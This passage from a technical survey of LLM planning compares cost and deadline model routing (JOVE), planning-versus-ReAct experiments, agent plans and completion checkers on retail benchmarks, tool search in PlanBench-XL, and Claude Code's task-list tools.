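Here $v_i$ is the time JOVE allows for step $i$ with the chosen model, $\mu$ is the deadline, and $d^{\text{plan}}$ is the time set aside for writing the plan and choosing the models. With a 16-second deadline and 2 seconds of planning, 14 seconds remain for the steps. If JOVE allows 9 seconds for t1, 4 for t2 and 3 for t3, the answer is ready 12 seconds after the steps start. A stronger model that needs 6 seconds for t3 would raise this to 15 seconds, so JOVE could use it only with a faster model for t1. Because t2 finishes 5 seconds before t1, a model that takes up to 5 seconds longer for t2 would not delay the answer.

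### A running price on spending

Among the choices that meet the deadline, JOVE looks for the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i \in N} \left[ \frac{1}{n}\left( q_i(a_i) + k\,h_i\,I_i(a_i) \right) - \lambda\,\hat{c}_i(a_i, h_i) \right].$$

In this score, $n$ is the number of steps and $q_i$ is a slightly optimistic estimate of the chance that the model gets step $i$ right. $I_i$ measures how much JOVE would learn from a check, and $k$ is the weight on learning (5 in the main experiments). $\hat{c}_i$ is the expected cost of running the step and any check on it. JOVE finds the best combination with a standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which involve yes-or-no choices and linear constraints.

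The remaining symbol, $\lambda$, is a running price on spending. It starts at zero, and after query $t$ JOVE updates it to

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_t + \alpha\,(C_t - \gamma)\right),$$

where $C_t$ is what the query actually cost, $\gamma$ is the average budget per query ($0.0002) and $\alpha$ sets how fast the price reacts (100). Overspending raises the price and makes expensive models less attractive for later queries.

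On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, the first 50 queries cost an average of $0.0023 each, more than 11 times the budget. That would raise $\lambda$ to about 10.5, so spending an extra $0.001 on one step would lower the score by 0.0105. In a four-step plan, a model that costs $0.001 more is then worth using only if it raises the step's estimated chance of being correct by more than about 4 percentage points. The average cost fell to $0.0008 over the next 50 queries and to $0.0002 from the 201st onwards.

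The budget is therefore a long-run average, so a hard question can cost more if easier ones cost less. Someone who must not exceed a fixed sum on a particular job needs a different method. Wang and colleagues maximise the chance that a single job finishes within its budget and deadline. Their system can run several attempts at a step in parallel, and it chooses again after each round based on the money and time left. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 94%. They tested the system on programming and formal proofs, where a program can check whether an attempt has worked. JOVE pays for checks because its questions have no such test.

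### Learning from past calls

JOVE converts the text describing a step, its inputs and a candidate model into a list of 384 numbers, $\phi$, so that similar texts produce similar lists. It then estimates quality as

$$q = \phi^\top \hat{\theta} + \beta u, \qquad u = \sqrt{\phi^\top G^{-1} \phi},$$

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The weights $\hat{\theta}$ come from a regression on the verdicts of past checks. The matrix $G$ accumulates the $\phi$ lists from those checks, so the uncertainty $u$ is large when few of them resemble the current case. Adding $\beta u$ (with $\beta$ = 0.25) makes JOVE try models that it knows little about.

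The value of a check is $I = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+u^2)$, which shrinks as similar checks accumulate. JOVE pays for a check if $kI/n$ is at least $\lambda$ times its expected cost. While $\lambda$ is near zero, nearly every check meets this condition, which helps explain the early overspending.

JOVE needs no checks to measure cost and time, because it can record both on every call. It estimates them for each model by averaging that model's past calls, giving more weight to calls on similar steps. A call on an identical step counts only about 2.7 times as much as one on a step with nothing in common, so the estimates probably stay close to the model's overall averages. This may be good enough for short questions that need one call per step, but JOVE's experiments don't cover long agent jobs as steps, where costs vary much more.

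### The deadline rule

Average times are a poor basis for a deadline because steps often take longer than average. JOVE allows a 10% chance that a query is late and divides this equally among the steps. With five steps, each gets 2%, so $v_i$ is the time within which the step finishes in 98% of cases (its 98th percentile). If every step finishes within its $v_i$, the answer arrives on time. The chance that at least one step takes longer is at most 5 × 2% = 10%, even if whatever slows one step also slows the others.

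The rule is cautious because one slow step doesn't necessarily make the whole plan late. The other steps will usually finish well before their limits, and the slow one may not be on the critical path. Suppose five steps form a chain, and each takes 1 second 97% of the time and 5 seconds otherwise. The 98th percentile for each step is 5 seconds, so JOVE allows 25 seconds for the chain. If the delays are independent, two or more steps are slow less than 1% of the time, so the chain finishes within 9 seconds about 99% of the time. JOVE would still reject these models for a 20-second deadline, and might have to use worse ones.

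*JOVE* also describes a version in which the solver gives steps on the longest path a larger share of the 10%. This lowers their planned times and leaves more models to choose from.

In the experiments, 96.0–98.7% of queries from the 201st onwards met the 16-second deadline, depending on the benchmark. The target was 90%. Over the first 50 queries, only 56.9% were on time on LiveBench-Reasoning, a set of logic problems, and 75.6% on MMLU-Pro. A 98th percentile is hard to estimate from a few calls, because with fewer than 50 equally weighted calls it is just the slowest one so far. A new installation would need realistic starting estimates, or a trial period in which late answers do no harm.

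### Accuracy, cost and time

The other two benchmarks were Bamboogle, whose questions require combining two facts, and GPQA, which has difficult science questions. Eight models were available to JOVE, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to Mistral Large.

Four baselines used only Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, with no budget or deadline. In one, the model answered directly, and in another it reasoned step by step first (chain of thought). In the other two, Skeleton-of-Thought and Plato, it wrote an outline and filled in the parts in parallel. Three other methods had the same budget as JOVE. WR-Online learns which model should answer the whole question but doesn't account for the deadline. The two knapsack methods are designed to use all the money and time allowed, with spending that rises or falls along each path. The last two columns are averages over the four benchmarks.

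| Method | Bamboogle | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | GPQA | Seconds | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 47.5% | 47.3% | 31.4% | 45.1% | 40.0 | $0.71 |
| Chain of thought | 51.7% | 54.1% | 39.2% | 54.2% | 58.6 | $0.82 |
| Skeleton-of-Thought | 48.9% | 52.0% | 33.4% | 50.9% | 88.5 | $3.65 |
| Plato | 46.5% | 52.8% | 38.4% | 60.3% | 120.8 | $2.72 |
| WR-Online | 43.3% | 45.7% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 19.4 | $0.20 |
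| Knapsack, rising | 48.0% | 41.0% | 32.2% | 39.0% | 7.9 | $0.22 |
| Knapsack, falling | 44.3% | 42.6% | 33.2% | 41.2% | 8.7 | $0.20 |
| JOVE | 49.3% | 54.8% | 41.3% | 52.7% | 7.1 | $0.22 |

JOVE was about as accurate as chain of thought on average (49.5% against 49.8%), at just over a quarter of the cost and an eighth of the time. Compared with direct answers, it cost 3.2 times less and was 5.6 times faster. These averages hide a large difference between benchmarks, as the direct answers show:

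| Benchmark | Seconds, direct / JOVE | Cost per 1,000 queries, direct / JOVE |
|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 14.1 / 3.7 | $0.20 / $0.22 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.4 / 6.7 | $0.53 / $0.20 |
| LiveBench-Reasoning | 41.2 / 8.7 | $1.05 / $0.23 |
| GPQA | 59.5 / 9.3 | $1.06 / $0.25 |

On Bamboogle, JOVE cost slightly more than asking Qwen3-32B directly. There is little to save on a short question, and JOVE adds the cost of making a plan and running some checks.

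Some of JOVE's advantage over the first four baselines may come from the choice of models, since JOVE could use GPT-OSS-120B or Mistral Large and those baselines could use only Qwen3-32B. Having each of the eight models answer the questions directly would have shown how much of the gain depends on having a plan. The knapsack methods are a better comparison because they spent about as much as JOVE. They scored more than 9 points lower on average, which suggests that learning which model suits which step raises scores considerably.

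Each question also appeared four times, with plans of two, three, four and five steps, so JOVE could learn from steps very similar to those it would see again. JOVE doesn't store answers, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro was slightly higher, at 55.8%, when each question appeared only once. But MMLU-Pro supplied 12,000 questions and Bamboogle has only 125, so without the repeats JOVE would have had far less to learn from on Bamboogle.

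### Paying for checks

The checker in these experiments was Qwen3-235B, a larger model that reads the question, the step and its output and returns true or false. If it returns false because t1 gave the wrong year, the user still receives the wrong answer. The verdict only makes JOVE less likely to give similar steps to the model that ran t1. In SPIN and the LLM-Modulo loop, a failed check stops the plan.

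JOVE's accuracy on Bamboogle was 49.3% when it chose which steps to check, and between 33.6% and 42.3% when it checked steps at random, at five different rates. Checking every step did not give the highest accuracy of the five rates, possibly because it left less money for running the steps.

The checker's accuracy is unknown because the benchmarks have correct answers only for whole questions. JOVE's theoretical analysis assumes the checker's mistakes average out, but the prompt instructs the checker to prefer "false" when unsure, which could make some models look worse than they are. Even when the checker approved all five steps of a plan, the final answer was right only 87.3% of the time.

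Some of the remaining errors could come from the plan itself. JOVE maximises the average share of correct steps, which leads to correct answers only if the planner has split the question properly. If t1 and t2 asked when construction began instead of when the buildings opened, the models could get every step right and answer 34 years instead of 24. The checker would approve each step, and those approvals would count in favour of the models JOVE had chosen. The average also weights all steps equally. If the year in t1 is wrong but t2 and the subtraction in t3 are correct, the plan scores two out of three, although the user gets a wrong answer.

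## Comparing advance plans with step-by-step action

JOVE fixes every step before the first one runs, so if t1 returns something unexpected, the rest of the plan stays the same. ReAct can change course after each result, but it never produces a complete plan for a validator to check.

### A job that suits each approach

Suppose someone wants to know the price of a camera at six shops. All six lookups are known from the start, and none depends on another. A planner can write them in one call, a validator can confirm that no shop is missing, and the executor can run them all at once. An agent that chooses one lookup at a time would be slower and might stop early, as ReAct did on the film questions in the LLMCompiler paper.

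Suppose an online shop has stopped accepting orders. The first step is to read the error log, which might show a full disk, an expired certificate, a faulty update or a problem at the payment company. Each calls for a different second step. If the repair takes three checks and each has four possible results, a complete advance plan needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 branches. An agent that chooses each step after seeing the previous result has to work out only one of them.

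Most jobs fall in between. If each step independently has a 95% chance of producing the result the planner expected, an eight-step plan runs unchanged 66% of the time. At 80%, that drops to 17%. One compromise is to write a plan and revise it when a result is unexpected. SPIN's early stopping is a limited version of this, since it can drop later steps but not change them.

### Accuracy and token cost

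*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several approaches using GPT-4o mini. Direct answering and chain of thought each take one call to the model. Three others take several calls: ReAct, a linear plan with one call per step, and a DAG plan written in JSON.

Each cell below gives the score and the average number of tokens per task. The maths and coding scores are the percentage of problems solved. In the writing tasks, the model must write a story that includes the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and the score is the percentage of answers that appear. For HotpotQA, the model receives the relevant text, and the score measures how well its answer matches the correct one. The last column shows the researchers' method, which chooses an approach for each task.

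| Task | Chain of thought | ReAct | Linear plan | DAG plan | Chosen per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 93.2 / 396 | 91.7 / 2,700 | 92.3 / 2,443 | 90.7 / 1,943 | 93.6 / 517 |
| Competition maths | 50.7 / 890 | 44.8 / 5,866 | 52.1 / 10,521 | 48.1 / 4,330 | 52.4 / 2,560 |
| Coding | 86.3 / 725 | 90.1 / 3,422 | 83.2 / 7,887 | 84.0 / 3,857 | 88.6 / 846 |
| Story, 5 answers | 49.8 / 591 | 62.0 / 3,552 | 62.8 / 8,630 | 64.6 / 3,432 | 59.2 / 2,903 |
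| Story, 10 answers | 51.2 / 816 | 63.0 / 4,966 | 54.2 / 18,784 | 64.1 / 6,596 | 55.7 / 1,462 |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 / 1,467 | 53.5 / 5,181 | 63.2 / 8,255 | 65.5 / 6,600 | 65.3 / 1,640 |

Neither planning nor ReAct is better in every case. DAG plans averaged 69.5 over the six rows, linear plans 68.0 and ReAct 67.5. DAG plans and ReAct used similar numbers of tokens, while linear plans used about twice as many. On maths, chain of thought did about as well as any of the three with a fraction of the tokens.

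The experiment barely tested ReAct's main advantage, adapting to what it finds, because none of the methods had tools. The model wrote ReAct's "results" itself. In one coding example, it wrote a function and then described calling it, although nothing ran. The scores are therefore weak evidence about jobs like the broken online shop.

Liu and colleagues suggest that DAG plans suit writing because independent parts can proceed in parallel. This is doubtful, because no two steps in the prompt's three-step example plan could run at the same time. The second step depends on the first, and the third depends on both. GPT-4o mini seems to have copied at least the example's length, since the DAG method averaged 4.0 to 4.2 calls on every task, one to plan and about three to execute. Linear plans usually took five to eight calls, so the DAG plans may have been cheaper simply because they were shorter.

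### A rule for choosing

The researchers' method picks an approach in three stages:

1. The model judges whether the task has clear logical steps, needs repeated attempts or involves gathering varied information. The prompt recommends a direct answer for simple tasks, single-call reasoning for logical ones, a linear plan for strictly ordered work, ReAct for repeated attempts and a DAG plan for broad information gathering.
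2. The software runs the chosen approach.
3. The model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1, and the software accepts anything from 0.7 upwards. Otherwise it tries a direct answer, then a randomly chosen single-call method, then a randomly chosen multi-call method.

Planning only when needed scored 69.1 on average, almost the same as DAG plans, with 37% of the tokens. Single-call methods produced about 85% of the final answers, so most of the token savings come from skipping unnecessary planning.

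The rule did worst on stories with ten answers, where planning helped most. DAG plans beat chain of thought by 13 points on these stories, but the rule captured less than 5 of those points. It averaged only 1.57 calls per task, so the model must often have chosen a method that needs few calls and then given its own incomplete story a high confidence score. The fallback order is also odd, because a rejected DAG plan leads to a direct answer, which is usually the weakest method.

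It is hard to tell how much the confidence check contributes. The coding score was 88.55% with the check and 85.98% without it, but these figures correspond to 116 of 131 problems and 141 of 164, so the two versions may have been tested on different sets of problems.

A further experiment varied the sizes of the planner and the executor separately, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on competition maths. A larger executor raised accuracy much more than a larger planner did. The smaller models without reasoning training often failed to write a plan in the required format. A developer with a limited budget is therefore probably better off spending it on the executor, once the planner can follow the format.

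### Giving an agent a plan to follow

An agent can also have a plan and still choose its own actions. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested this on retail tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, such as changing orders or arranging returns. Someone wrote a plan by hand for each task, and the software added it to the agent's instructions. For a customer who wants to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp, the plan gives a short instruction for each step and then the order:

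```
auth -> profile -> order -> bottle_variant -> lamp_variant
     -> confirm -> adjust -> apply
```

No program enforces this order, so the experiment measures the value of a plan as advice. In the control condition, the agent received words from the shop's policy in random order, with the same word count and label as the plan. This separates the effect of the plan's content from the effect of a longer prompt.

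Zhang and colleagues matched the two conditions by model, task and repetition, which gave 265 pairs from four models and 23 tasks. The plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36), a net gain of 19 successes.

This evidence is modest, because a 95% interval, the more usual standard, would be about a fifth wider and would just about reach zero. The gain also depends on which models are in the sample. It was about 13 points for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo, 4 for Doubao Pro and −1 for Kimi, and the 90% interval includes zero if either DeepSeek or Qwen is left out. The shuffled text doesn't seem to have exaggerated the gain by hurting performance, since agents did 1.9 points better with it than with no added text, a difference well within chance.

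The plans improved results by 13.0 points on complex tasks, compared with 2.1 on simpler ones. This makes sense, because a longer task has more steps to miss. But the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory, and it is based on a single division of 23 tasks.

A bigger concern is that the plans may contain information a planner wouldn't have in advance. There is no record of what the plans' author could see while writing them. The plan for the bottle and lamp includes the customer's order of preference for the lamp's power source and a step for what to do if the customer changes the request. A customer might mention these details only during the conversation. If the author knew how each conversation would go, the 7-point gain overstates what an ordinary advance plan could achieve.

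Plans that Qwen wrote itself raised its success rate by 17 points compared with the shuffled text, about as much as the handwritten plans did. The other three models did somewhat worse with their own plans than with the handwritten ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

### Checking the work before releasing it

In a separate retail experiment with six models and 16 tasks, Zhang and colleagues added a check after the agent finishes. The same model reads up to eight of the last messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decides whether the task is complete. It can't look at the shop's database during this check.

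| Retail outcome | Runs | Rejected | Not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92 | 16 (17%) | 76 |
| Wrong | 137 | 83 (61%) | 54 |

Of the 130 runs that the checker passed, 58% were correct, compared with 40% of all 229 runs. This is a considerable improvement for less than a cent per run, but 42% of the passed runs were still wrong. On a small set of airline tasks, the checker again rejected 61% of wrong outcomes (25 of 41), but it also rejected 41% of correct ones (7 of 17).

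The checker runs after the agent finishes its work but before the result is released, so rejecting a run doesn't reverse a refund or cancellation the agent has already made. It also doesn't repair rejected runs, so someone has to deal with each one. A validator that tests a plan before execution avoids both problems, but it can't detect whether the agent later gave the customer the wrong lamp.

Whether the handwritten plans or the checker is worth more depends on the cost of a mistake. The researchers assigned money values to successes and to wrong results that pass as complete. With a loss of $2 per wrong result, the plans were worth slightly more than the checker ($1.97 against $1.53 per run). With a loss of $200, the checker was worth far more ($97 against $35). These figures exclude the cost of writing the plans and handling rejected cases.

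### When the agent has to find its tools

Advance planning assumes that the planner knows which tools exist. In *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent can find tools only by searching. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can search for tools that use information it already has, tools that produce information it needs, or both. It has up to 100 turns, and in each one it searches, calls a tool or answers. The shortest solutions need five to nine tool calls.

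A planner couldn't write a HuggingGPT-style plan for these tasks at the start because it wouldn't know the tools' names or what they connect to, so every model worked step by step. The benchmark measures how well models adapt but doesn't compare them with an advance planner.

| Model | Correct answers | Average turns | Invalid tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 19.6 | 0.7% |
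| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 31.4 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 57.9 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 22.9 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 19.1 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.1% | 10.8 | 51.7% |

Four smaller models scored below 3%. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

The benchmark can also block tools during a task, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Being able to change course helps an agent little if it rarely finds the alternative.

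A blocked tool can return an error message, return a useless value without warning, or be replaced by a similar tool that does something else. The silent failures did the most harm. In one example, a tool that should return a refund's status returns "tuna". Across four models, agents passed such values on to a later tool in 42% of cases, but they never passed on an error message.

An advance plan would be no safer here than step-by-step action, since an executor that fills in placeholders automatically would pass "tuna" straight to the next step. Checking each output as it arrives would help with either approach. A rule that lists the permitted refund statuses would reject "tuna", but it would accept "approved" even if the shop had refused the refund.

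In 72% of GPT-5.4's failed runs, the agent obtained something useful, then made an unhelpful call and never made progress again. Before 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward. Agents tended to use tools from their latest searches, although in 45% of cases a useful one had turned up more than two searches earlier.

When the software told agents to keep going after a wrong answer, up to five times, accuracy on blocked tasks mostly rose by less than 5 points. Models that more often searched backwards from the information they needed did better (a correlation of 0.80 across the ten models), though stronger models may both search this way more often and score higher for other reasons. A written plan that recorded the goal and the useful tools found so far might help agents return to the right route, but Liu and colleagues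 didn't test one.

### Task lists in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works step by step, reading files, editing them and running commands, and it can keep a record of this kind in a task list as it goes. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, `TaskCreate` adds a task, and `TaskUpdate` changes a task's status, details or dependencies, or deletes it. `TaskList` and `TaskGet` let the model read the list. An older tool, `TodoWrite`, replaced the whole list with every change.

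A task starts as pending, becomes in progress when Claude begins work on it, and ends as completed. Suppose a user asks for card payments in an online shop, and task 2, saving the payments, depends on task 1, adding the payment form. While working on task 1, Claude discovers that the database needs a new column. It adds that as task 4 and updates task 2, which might now look like this:

```json
{"id": "2", "subject": "Save card payments",
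 "status": "pending", "blockedBy": ["1", "4"]}
```

The field names `subject` and `blockedBy` appear in Oh My OpenCode, an independent program that imitates these tools. An advance plan would have had to account for the missing column before anyone looked at the database.

The list also remains after compaction, in which Claude Code shortens a long conversation to free up space. Several sessions can share one list, and Anthropic's *Glossary* describes teams of agents that coordinate this way. Claude updates the list and decides what to do next; the list itself doesn't run anything, unlike LLMCompiler's task-fetching unit.

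The documentation for these features gives no figures on whether they improve the work. By November 2026, Claude Code provided the list tools by default only on Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic says it turned them off for newer models because those models keep track of multi-step work without a written checklist, and because the tools take up space in the prompt. It now recommends turning them on only for applications that log or display the agent's progress.

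This is a product decision, not an experiment, but it suggests Anthropic sees little benefit from the list for a strong model working alone. The list may be more useful to teams. Without the tools, agents have to coordinate through messages, so they have no shared record of which tasks are waiting for others.

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which Claude works out an approach before coding and presents it for approval. The request stays open until the user answers. Even if the model could do the job equally well without writing the plan down, a written plan gives the user something to approve or reject before the code changes.
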